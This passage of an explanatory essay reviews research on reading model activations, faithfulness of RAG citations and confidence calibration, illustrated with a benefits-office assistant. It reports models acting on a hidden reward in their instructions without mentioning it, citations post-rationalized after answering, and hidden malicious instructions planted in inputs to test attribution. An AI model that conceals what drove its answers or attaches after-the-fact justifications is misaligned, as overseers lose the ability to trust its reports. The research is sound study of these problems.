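The edited text contains the word "mouse", so it could have produced that result simply by making the word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked the model for a random odd number, but the instructions contained a piece of code that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, much like the models that used hints without acknowledging them, but the descriptions of its activations did mention it. When the experimenters changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model accordingly, it gave odd numbers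 much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. The information about the reward in those activations was evidently influencing the answer.

In another case, an early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. The descriptions suggested that it persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

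The descriptions also contain invented details. One description of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that was not in the passage. The description of the couplet quoted a line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that appeared nowhere in the conversation. Training did not reduce the rate of false claims, probably because a false detail can still help the reconstructor. Naming the wrong Korean source, for example, still points to roughly the right activation. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

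Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for general themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several positions in the text. These rules come from claims about the input, which a reader can check. For example, a caseworker can check whether the file mentions a missed appointment. She has no comparable way to check a claim that the model regards the claimant as unreliable, and nobody has measured how often such claims are made up.

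### Whether the second model needs the activations

A verbalizer is itself a capable language model. Activations contain a great deal of information about the input text, so it could work out what the text was and then say what it would itself conclude. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier methods for this. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without further training, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions, as an activation oracle does. The tests asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For comparison, Li and colleagues gave an untrained copy of the same model the original text and the question, with no activations. The average accuracies were:

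| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, with activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, with activations | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Original text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

A method can therefore score well on these tests even if it reveals nothing about the target beyond what a reader could work out from the text.

Li and colleagues then tested for information that only the target could have. They invented people and trained the target, but not the verbalizer, on their biographies. Both methods scored zero. After they trained the verbalizer on the same kind of biographies, it began to give correct answers. Its accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.50 even when the target had not been trained on the biographies, so those correct answers came from the verbalizer's own training.

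The zero scores are not conclusive, because the activations might not have held the facts in a readable form at the layers tested. A simple classifier that Li and colleagues trained on the target's activations recovered the facts only 18–38% of the time. But the verbalizer also stated facts that the target hadn't learned, which is hard to explain away.

Li and colleagues' objection still applies to part of the evidence, although they did not test natural language autoencoders and their models were much smaller than Claude Opus 4.6. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the target can guess "rabbit" from a carrot and a line ending in "grab it", and the reward for even numbers was in the instructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a model with the full text would probably do well on their accuracy tests. The steering experiments are better evidence because they show that the target's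 activations carry the information and that it affects the output. But they show this only for the few cases the researchers edited, and the editing often failed.

A benefits office could apply the same control to a description of its assistant. It would give the file, without any activations, to another copy of the verbalizer and ask how the assistant probably interpreted it. If this copy also writes that the missed appointment counted against the claimant, the description from the activations adds little to what a reader of the file could guess. Li and colleagues suggest a sharper test that uses inputs to which the target and the verbalizer would respond differently. If the verbalizer changes its response when it receives the target's activations, it is probably using information from them.

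## What a citation establishes

A caseworker cannot check a description of the assistant's activations, but she can look up a rule it cites. The citation is correct if the rule supports the statement it is attached to, even if the rule had no influence on the recommendation. A citation is faithful only if the source both supports the statement and influenced the model in producing it.

### How a citation gets attached

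Software can search for a source after the model has written its answer. It may look for documents with similar wording, or use a separate model to judge which documents imply the answer. The first model did not have these documents in its input when it wrote the answer, so they can't have influenced the answer as input. It may have been trained on the same text, but showing that requires tracing the output to the training data, which is a different task.

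In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software first finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Some of these systems add citations through a separate search after the model has answered. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such citations unfaithful by design. The search doesn't take into account which documents the model used, although it could return one of them by luck.

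Other systems instruct the model to write citations as it answers. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, set out the order in which this happens. If $C$ stands for the documents, $Q$ for the question, $r$ for a statement and $e$ for its citation, then, leaving out any earlier statements,

$$r \sim p(\cdot \mid C, Q), \qquad e \sim p(\cdot \mid C, Q, r)$$

where $\sim$ means that the software draws the text from the model's probabilities. The model produces the statement and then a citation to go with it. The citation is therefore a short self-explanation written after the fact, even though the two appear on the screen together. It can be faithful, because the model had the documents in front of it when it wrote the statement, but nothing guarantees that it is.

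Researchers can also ignore the model's own citations and measure which documents changed its output. This is the only approach that tests for influence directly. Its reliability depends on the measurement, and it can identify a document that influenced the statement without supporting it.

### Conditions for a faithful citation

Under Wallat and colleagues' definition, a citation that links a statement to a document is faithful if it meets three conditions:

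1. The document is among those that the software retrieved for the model.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document had a causal effect on the statement.

They illustrate this with the question of Germany's capital. One retrieved document says the capital is Berlin, and another says Berlin has the best nightlife. If a model takes its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. A model that answers from memory might cite the same document because it matches the answer, which is post-rationalization. It might even cite the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears there. A reader can spot the nightlife citation as a mistake but can't tell the faithful citation from the post-rationalized one, because both point to the same document.

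In the benefits example, the possibilities are:

| | The rule influenced the refusal | The rule did not influence the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The rule supports refusal | Faithful citation | Correct but post-rationalized citation |
| The rule does not support refusal | The model misread the rule | Wrong citation |

If a model makes a mistake because it misread a rule, the definition excludes that rule, even though citing it would best explain the mistake. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason to look for influence separately from support, since a search for influence would find the misread passage when a search for supporting text might find nothing.

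Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is abstract, so they add two requirements for a faithful citation. If the relevant information in the cited document changes, the model should change its statement or reach the same one by other means. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same. It is hard to show that a model violates the first requirement, because a model that repeats its statement may have switched to other evidence or to memory. Their experiment tests the second requirement.

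### Moving a citation with a few words

The experiment used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to give answers with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions that Wikipedia can answer. The procedure was as follows:

1. For each question, the software retrieved five passages, and the model wrote an answer with citations.
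2. The experimenters took a short cited statement from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a passage that the model had not cited for that statement.
3. The model answered the question again, with the altered passage in its input.
4. The experimenters checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for that statement.

A few stray words at the end of a passage give no real support, so Wallat and colleagues took a citation to the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalization. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage was random, 57% when the model had rated it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

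The paper's summary says that "up to 57% of the citations" lack faithfulness, which is easy to misread. The figure comes from the least favourable of the three conditions and excludes the 30–37% of answers in which the original statement did not reappear. It measures how often the model cited a passage that the experimenters had tampered with, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The model's original citation might have been faithful in many of these cases. Conversely, a model that answers from memory and then carefully picks a supporting passage would pass the test, even though its citations are post-rationalized.

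### A controlled reproduction

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeats the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answers that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cites a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then add "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gives the same answer but now cites the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger is still there.

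They also added a control, which is to run the model on the same passages without the planted words. The effect of the planting is then

$$P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

For passages that the model retrieved but did not cite, the second term is zero by construction. Taking the words out restores the original input, and the model, which always chose its most probable token, gives its original answer. The results for these passages were:

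| Question set | Source of passages | Claims whose citation followed the planted words |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 (14.0%) |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 (9.1%) |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 (14.8%) |
| RAGTruth | Web | 25 of 864 (2.9%) |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as about one citation in seven. Pooling the three sets gives 145 of 1,123, or 12.9%, which is closer to one in eight.

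The control matters more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The experimenters selected these passages because the model cited them, so the citation rate without the planted words was 100%. With the words planted, the model cited them somewhere in its new answer in 79–90% of cases, which does not by itself show post-rationalization. It cited them for the planted claim in 11–20% of cases.

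The control can't explain the difference between 57% and about 14%, since it subtracts nothing in the condition that produced both figures. Part of the difference comes from the denominator, because Khan and Bhuyan count every claim, including those that did not reappear in the second answer. If the original statement reappeared in 63–70% of Wallat and colleagues' cases, and the other cases count as not citing the altered passage, their 57% becomes 36–40%.

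The rest probably comes from the models and the instructions. Command R+ could cite several passages for one statement, so it could add the altered passage and keep the original citation. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence and discarded answers that broke this rule, so the altered passage could be cited only in place of the original. They also planted four words, while Wallat and colleagues planted a statement that was often shorter. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. Even within the same experiment, results for Wikipedia and web passages differ too much for any of these figures to be quoted as a general rate.

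Khan and Bhuyan mention another interpretation of the result. They had told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage does contain the planted words of the claim, so citing it could be a clumsy way of following the instruction. They did not check by hand how often this reading was reasonable. On either interpretation, a match of a few words can determine where the model puts its citation, so the citation is poor evidence of where the model got its answer.

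### Rewarding correct answers

Developers increasingly train models to search for information by rewarding them for correct final answers. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such models, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, trained from the same Qwen model. None of them followed the planted words significantly less often than that Qwen model did. The differences ranged from 1.6 percentage points less often to 4.3 points more often, and only R-Search's 3.0-point increase on web passages was statistically significant.

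This is unsurprising, since the reward depends on the answer and, for R-Search, on steps in the search, so it doesn't penalize citing the wrong passage. But the experiment could reliably detect only changes of at least about 7 points, half the original rate on Natural Questions, and could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter. The models also worked from fixed passages with their own searching switched off, so the result may not hold when they look for evidence themselves.

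Changing the training reward might help. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, trained a search model with extra rewards for reasoning that stayed close to the retrieved text. It scored about 14% higher for using that text than a comparable Search-R1 model, and it also answered more questions correctly. Another language model judged whether the reasoning used the text, so the score reflects how the reasoning reads, not what caused it. Khan and Bhuyan propose a reward based on their own test, which would penalise a model whenever its citation follows planted words. This would test causation, but a model could learn to ignore planted words and still add its citations after writing the answer.

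### Measuring which sources mattered

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, looks for influence by ablation. It splits the model's input into sentences and makes a number of altered versions, each with a random half or so of the sentences removed. For each version it calculates how probable the original response still is. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

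Here $p$ is the probability of the original response, and $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if not. The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score, and $b$ is a constant. The fitting procedure sets most of the weights to zero, which works because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 altered versions were enough for an input of 98 sentences, so an attribution takes about 32 times as much compute as the response.

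Unlike a citation that the model writes, these scores predict that removing the highest-scoring sentences will make the response much less likely, and anyone with access to the model can test this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that removing these sentences lowered the response's likelihood more than removing sentences chosen by attention weights or by similarity to the response. They also hid malicious instructions in the input, and ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time. A search for supporting text would probably not find such an instruction, because the instruction causes the output without being evidence for it.

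SelfCite uses ablation to choose between citations that the model has already proposed. If $E$ is the cited text and $C \setminus E$ is the input without it, then

$$\text{necessity} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

These two measures resemble the deletion measures that researchers use for highlighted words, except that a higher value is better on both. When SelfCite adds them, $\log p(r \mid C)$ cancels out, and the sum compares the statement's probability given only the cited text with its probability given the rest of the context. SelfCite generates up to ten candidate citations per statement and keeps the one with the highest sum. Chuang and colleagues also trained the model to prefer such citations.

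On a benchmark of questions about long documents, the two steps together raised the average citation score from 73.8 to 79.1 out of 100. The score depends on GPT-4o's judgment of whether the cited text supports the statement. The increase therefore shows that choosing citations by their influence made them more correct, but it doesn't measure how much more faithful they became.

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents MIRAGE, a method that avoids repeated deletion. MIRAGE finds the words in an answer whose probabilities change when the documents are present, then uses gradients to trace each of those words to particular documents. Its attributions agreed with human judgments of support in 79–87% of cases on average, depending on the settings. But a separate model achieved 84% by only checking whether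 a document implied the answer, with no access to the model that wrote the answer. Agreement with human judgments therefore can't show that an attribution is faithful.

### The cited rule and the missed appointment

Consider a variation on the benefits example in which the assistant receives the text of the regulations together with the file. It recommends refusal with a probability of 0.88 and cites the eligibility rule. Someone at the office deletes one passage at a time and also tries each passage alone:

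| Passage | Refusal probability without it | Refusal probability with only this passage | Necessity | Sufficiency | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rule | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.38 | −0.36 |
| Missed-appointment note | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.92 | −0.23 | 0.69 |

Deleting the rule barely changes the probability, while deleting the note lowers it by 0.53. The note clearly mattered in this file, and SelfCite's criterion would rank it above the rule as a citation for the refusal. The small drop from deleting the rule does not prove that the rule had no influence.

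The rule might matter only when the note is absent. Suppose that deleting both passages lowers the probability to 0.12. The rule then makes a difference of $0.35 - 0.12 = 0.23$ without the note, but only 0.02 with it. The note was nearly enough for a refusal by itself, so deleting the rule alone had little effect. A backup pathway inside the model can mask a component's influence in the same way.

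Deletion can also miss the rule's influence if a letter in the file quotes the rule. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their formula to become less accurate when the input repeats information. Deleting all the copies together would reveal the rule's influence.

Or the model may have learned the rule in training, so that the assistant could apply it whether or not anyone supplies the text. In that case the document had little influence and citing it is unfaithful, but "I recommended refusal because of the eligibility rule" could still be true. Deleting text from the input can't test that explanation, because the model would still remember the rule. The office could change the rule's income limit in the supplied text so that the claimant qualifies. But if the assistant still recommends refusal, the cause could be its memory of the real rule or the note.

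A citation's faithfulness also depends on which words it is attached to. ContextCite can score any part of a response, holding the part before it fixed. Suppose the assistant writes "Refuse. Claims above the income limit fail under the eligibility rule." The second sentence would be much less likely without the text of the rule, so the citation is probably faithful to that sentence. The recommendation to refuse hardly depended on the text. A caseworker who sees one citation at the end of the paragraph will naturally read it as the basis for both.

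Holding the earlier text fixed can also hide an influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that says a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The second statement follows from the first, so removing his year of birth from the documents may not affect the stated age. Similarly, if the assistant wrote "the claimant has not cooperated" before recommending refusal, the appointment note could get a low score for the recommendation even though it led to the remark about cooperation.

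### How often the source does not support the statement

Correctness is a simpler test than faithfulness, and many citations fail it. The benchmark that Chuang and colleagues used also covers commercial models, which were given one example of how to cite. Across its five sets of questions, GPT-4o's cited passages supported the statement 54% to 90% of the time, and Claude 3 Sonnet's did so 66% to 94% of the time. A model with 8 billion parameters reached 79% to 93% after training on citations, including the SelfCite steps, so citation training seems to matter more than size.

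Models can also leave citations out. In Qi and colleagues' tests of two small models from 2023, more than half of the sentences had no citation, despite instructions to include them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model, did better in Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, but 9% to 30% of its answers, depending on the question set, still broke the rule of one citation per sentence.

An average score can hide the most important omissions. Wallat and colleagues describe an answer about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* spends in a coma. The model attached citations to the word "novel" and to the title, which was already in the question, but none to "three months", the only thing the user had asked about. Such an answer would get a perfect score for precision if all its citations were correct.

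These figures come from benchmarks, mostly of models from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-4o graded its own citations. None of them is a current error rate for a product in use, and a developer can change the model, the search or the instructions at any time. An office that relies on citations would do better to check a sample of its own. If 30 of 200 randomly chosen citations did not support their statements, the estimated error rate would be 15%, plus or minus about 5 percentage points.

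### Citations and readers' trust

A citation that doesn't support its claim does harm mainly when readers don't notice, and an experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, AAAI 2025) suggests that most won't. In the experiment, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. For some of those who saw citations, the links led to pages about earlier participants' questions.

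GPT-4 wrote all the answers. The software then used each finished answer as a web search query and cited the top results, so even the relevant citations could not have been faithful.

Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. Participants checked citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10%. Checking meant moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address, so participants may have read the sources for even fewer answers.

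People gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Checking may not have reduced their trust, since people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citations (7.55 against 7.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

The ratings measure what people said about answers to their own questions, where little was at stake. A caseworker who is legally required to get the decision right may check more often, but may not if they have 60 files to get through. The result for random citations is still worrying, because it shows that a citation can increase people's trust without providing any evidence.

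### What a checked citation supports

A caseworker who checks the cited rule against the regulations learns whether the refusal has a legal basis, regardless of what led the assistant to its recommendation. A post-rationalized citation is as useful for this check as a faithful one.

Checking evidence can also reveal wrong answers, though how well this works depends on the task. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify documents and quote the evidence for their decisions, then compared the quotations with passages that people had marked. When GPT-4 correctly judged whether a research abstract supported a scientific claim, an average of 84% of its quoted evidence matched the marked passages. When it judged wrongly, only 12% did. They call this "external" faithfulness, meaning that good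 evidence accompanies good answers, whether or not the evidence produced them. On a set of health questions, the gap was much smaller, at 44% for correct answers and 36% for wrong ones, and was not statistically significant.

The source can be wrong or out of date. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) warns that even a correctly cited passage can mislead without further context, and that a model might pick out passages that favour one side, as people do. For example, the eligibility rule might have an exemption for people with a medical condition two pages later. The refusal would then be wrong even though the assistant cited the rule correctly. To find that out, the caseworker has to read beyond the cited passage and know that the doctor's letter in the file is relevant.

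If there is no exemption, the claimant could challenge how the rule was applied to her case and lose. She might never learn that the appointment note had tipped the recommendation, because nothing in the cited rule would give anyone a reason to look at the note.

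## What a calibrated confidence figure establishes

A caseworker can't recheck every recommendation against the regulations, but the office can find out how often the assistant is right. The 90% figure should show this, but it does so only if it is calibrated, meaning recommendations marked 90% are right about 90% of the time.

### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

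$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ is the right answer and $\hat{P}$ is the model's confidence. This is a condition on all the answers that share a figure, so a single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

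$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Suppose the office reviews 200 old recommendations. The assistant gave 100 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 80 of these were right. It gave the other 100 a confidence of 0.6, and 60 were right. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{100}{200} \, |0.80 - 0.90| + \tfrac{100}{200} \, |0.60 - 0.60| = 0.05$$

The overall error is 0.05, but the gap is 0.10 in the bin that contains the claimant's recommendation, so her "90%" should read 80%. The 80% is also an estimate, based on only 100 claims, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87% but is unlikely to be 90%.

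The result also depends on how the claims are grouped into bins, a weakness that *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions. If 70 of the claims marked 0.6 had been right, the error would be 0.10 with two bins but zero with all 200 claims in one bin, because the assistant's overconfidence and underconfidence would cancel.

If answers that the assistant reports with 90% confidence are right only 80% of the time, the simplest fix is to show 80% instead. Guo and colleagues describe this method, called histogram binning, and several others that also learn a correction from cases with known answers.

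Checking calibration requires cases with known answers, which are hard for a benefits office to get. If the office counts a recommendation as right when it matches a caseworker's decision, the figure measures agreement with caseworkers, including agreement with their mistakes. If the office counts only refusals that went to appeal, the figure covers only people who appeal, and they may have stronger claims than those who don't.

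### A calibrated figure that is no use

The assistant was right on 140 of the 200 claims. If it had reported 70% every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but its figures would not have helped anyone decide which recommendations to check.

Discrimination is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

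$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. For the 200 claims, the three measures are:

| Figures shown | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as reported | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.205 |
| 80% and 60%, after correction | 0 | 0.62 | 0.200 |
| 70% for every claim | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |

The constant figure has a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) and the worst Brier score. Correcting 90% to 80% doesn't change AUROC, because the claims stay in the same order. An office that wants to know which recommendations to recheck needs discrimination, meaning confidence figures that tend to be higher for correct recommendations than for wrong ones. Calibration matters to a claimant who reads "90%" as a nine in ten chance.

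### Where the figure comes from

One source of a confidence figure is the probability the model gives to the word "refuse". This measures how likely the model is to write the word, not how likely refusal is to be right. In the earlier comparison, the probability was 0.82 when the file recorded a missed appointment and 0.47 when it recorded a kept one. If attendance has no bearing on eligibility, refusal is equally likely to be right in both cases, so at least one of these numbers must be a bad estimate of that likelihood. Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, add that token probabilities are sensitive to the question's wording.

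Reasoning text makes the problem worse. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, but realised that a model which has just written "therefore the answer should be C" will give "C" a very high probability. That probability may not reflect doubts the model expressed earlier in its reasoning. A partial remedy is to ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability of the word "true", which is still the probability of a word, but of one about correctness. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this for short answers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

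Users can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, even when the developer hides the probabilities. The number may reflect how people write about confidence more than any assessment of the answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that such figures partly mimic the language of the training text. Models also round as people do. In Michael and colleagues' tests of life expectancy estimates, 91% of the figures from models without reasoning training were multiples of five, against 61% from reasoning models. Asking for evidence may improve confidence estimates. In *Improving Large Language Model Confidence Estimates using Extractive Rationales for Classification*, dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025) had four models classify tweets about disasters, and the models' confidence estimates improved when the models also quoted the words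 that supported the classification.

One can also run the model many times and see how often its answers agree. Semantic entropy does this for free text by first grouping answers that mean the same thing, so that "refuse" and "reject the claim" count as one answer. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

If 20 runs give 14 refusals, 4 approvals and 2 requests for more information, the entropy $H$ is about 0.80. It would be 0 if all 20 agreed and 1.10 if they split evenly three ways. Disagreement is a good reason to doubt the answer, but agreement is weaker evidence that it is correct, since a model that misreads the eligibility rule may misread it every time.

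Finally, a separate program can learn to predict whether the model is right, using past cases with known answers. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained a linear probe on a model's activations. The probe's output correlated at 0.80 with how often the model answered each question correctly over repeated attempts. Of the four sources, only this one is trained to predict correctness directly, but it needs cases with reliable answers and may fail on claims unlike those it learned from.

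A fluent explanation is a poor substitute for any of these. Becker and Soatto found that a model assigned almost the same probability to the text of its explanations for wrong answers as to the text of those for right ones.

### Groups and changes in the population

Suppose the office corrects the claimant's figure to 80%. Of the 100 claims behind it, 75 came from people without a medical condition, and the assistant was right on 66 of them, or 88%. The other 25 came from people with a medical condition, and it was right on only 14, or 56%. The 80% figure is calibrated over all 100 claims but wrong for both groups. If the claimant has a medical condition, as the doctor's letter in her file suggests, the assistant is right on claims like hers only slightly more than half the time.

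A change in the population can also break calibration. If people with a medical condition come to make up half of the claims in this bin, accuracy falls to $0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.56 = 0.72$, but the corrected figure is still 80% because the assistant hasn't changed. Guo and colleagues assume that the cases used for the correction come from the same distribution as the cases it will apply to. In a benefits office, this assumption fails whenever the law changes. Becker and Soatto think it is the main problem with existing methods for language models, because it rarely holds in practice.

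### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces the single figure with a set of possible answers and a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. A simple version works as follows:

1. The office collects $n$ past claims with known right decisions, which the model did not train on.
2. For each claim, it calculates a score $s_i$, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right decision. A high score means that the model did badly.
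3. It chooses an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, such as 0.1, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold $q$ is the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. With 199 claims, this is the 180th score.
4. For a new claim, the set $C$ contains every decision whose score would be no higher than $q$.

If $q$ is 0.7, the set includes every decision to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. For the file with the missed appointment (0.82 for refusal and 0.18 for approval), it contains only refusal. For the file with the kept appointment (0.47 and 0.53), it contains both. The guarantee is

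$$P(Y_{\text{new}} \in C) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The guarantee requires the new claim and the past claims to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. It does not require the model's probabilities to be calibrated. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but a bad model will often produce sets that contain both decisions, in which case the caseworker at least knows that she has to decide for herself.

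The 90% guarantee applies across the office's many claims, not to each claimant, and it is easy to read too much into it when there are only two possible decisions. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 sets contain both decisions, so they always include the right one. If the other 500 contain one decision each and 400 of those are right, then 900 of the 1,000 sets contain the right decision and the guarantee holds. But a claimant whose set contains only "refuse" is in the single-decision group, where the assistant is right 80% of the time.

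The overall rate can also hide differences between groups, as calibration can. Coverage of 95% for three-quarters of claimants and 75% for the rest averages to 90%. If the office has enough past claims from each group, it can run the procedure separately for each, and the guarantee then applies to each group.

### What multicalibration adds

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires the confidence figure to be right within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. If $G$ is a group, the condition is

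$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p, \; \text{claim} \in G) \approx p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ and every } G \text{ on the list}$$

A program can work towards this by searching for a group and a confidence level with a large gap, adjusting the figure for those claims, and repeating until no large gaps remain. In the example, it would show 88% to claimants without a medical condition and 56% to those with one. These figures would also stay accurate if the proportions of the two groups changed, which the single figure of 80% did not. They would no longer be accurate if a change in the rules made the assistant less accurate within each group.

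This also improves discrimination, because the figures now use a fact that separates easier claims from harder ones. But the claimant still gets an average over a group, though a narrower one. If the list includes people with a medical condition and people over 60, the figures can still be wrong for people over 60 with a medical condition. Adding more groups helps only if each has enough claims to measure its accuracy. An accuracy of 56% on 25 claims has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so the office would need several hundred claims from each group to rely on such corrections.

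### How well recent models are calibrated

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models reported an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. The gap was largest on difficult questions, and the models were often underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people.

To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to estimate the probability that the guess was correct to within a certain number of years. They took the true probabilities from official life tables. For guesses within one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, while the true probability was under 10%. For guesses within 20 years, average confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%. Reasoning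 models were much better calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04, against 0.15 for the others. If the benefits assistant follows this pattern, its confidence figures will be too high on difficult claims, which most need a second look.

ConfidenceBench tested 15 somewhat newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were deliberately unanswerable without inside knowledge, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model that guessed at random and reported 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105.

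ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Their evidence for this is thin, because the two models in question have the same Brier score to three decimal places, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The wide spread between models is a more robust finding, and it means that good calibration in one product is little reason to expect it in another.

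A model can be badly calibrated and still rank its answers usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to estimate its chance for each. They excluded problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The average estimate for these was 62%, but the model resolved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving 50% every time. But its AUROC was 0.714, where 0.5 is chance, and it resolved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70.

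The ranking result is fragile because it rests on only nine successes, some of which used the same argument. The selection may also make the overconfidence look worse than it is on ordinary problems, because a model that picks the problems with its highest estimates will tend to pick ones it has overestimated. Something similar could happen if the office showed caseworkers only the highest-confidence recommendations.

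### The effect of post-training

After training a language model to predict text, developers train it to follow instructions and give answers that people like. This post-training usually makes models more accurate but less well calibrated. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models before and after post-training, using the token probabilities of multiple-choice answers. Average expected calibration error rose from 0.06 before post-training to 0.22 for the post-trained models in their normal chat format. The increase ranged from 0.05 for the larger Llama 3.1 model to 0.36 for the smaller Gemma 3 model. Most of the increase came from post-training, and a little came from the chat format.

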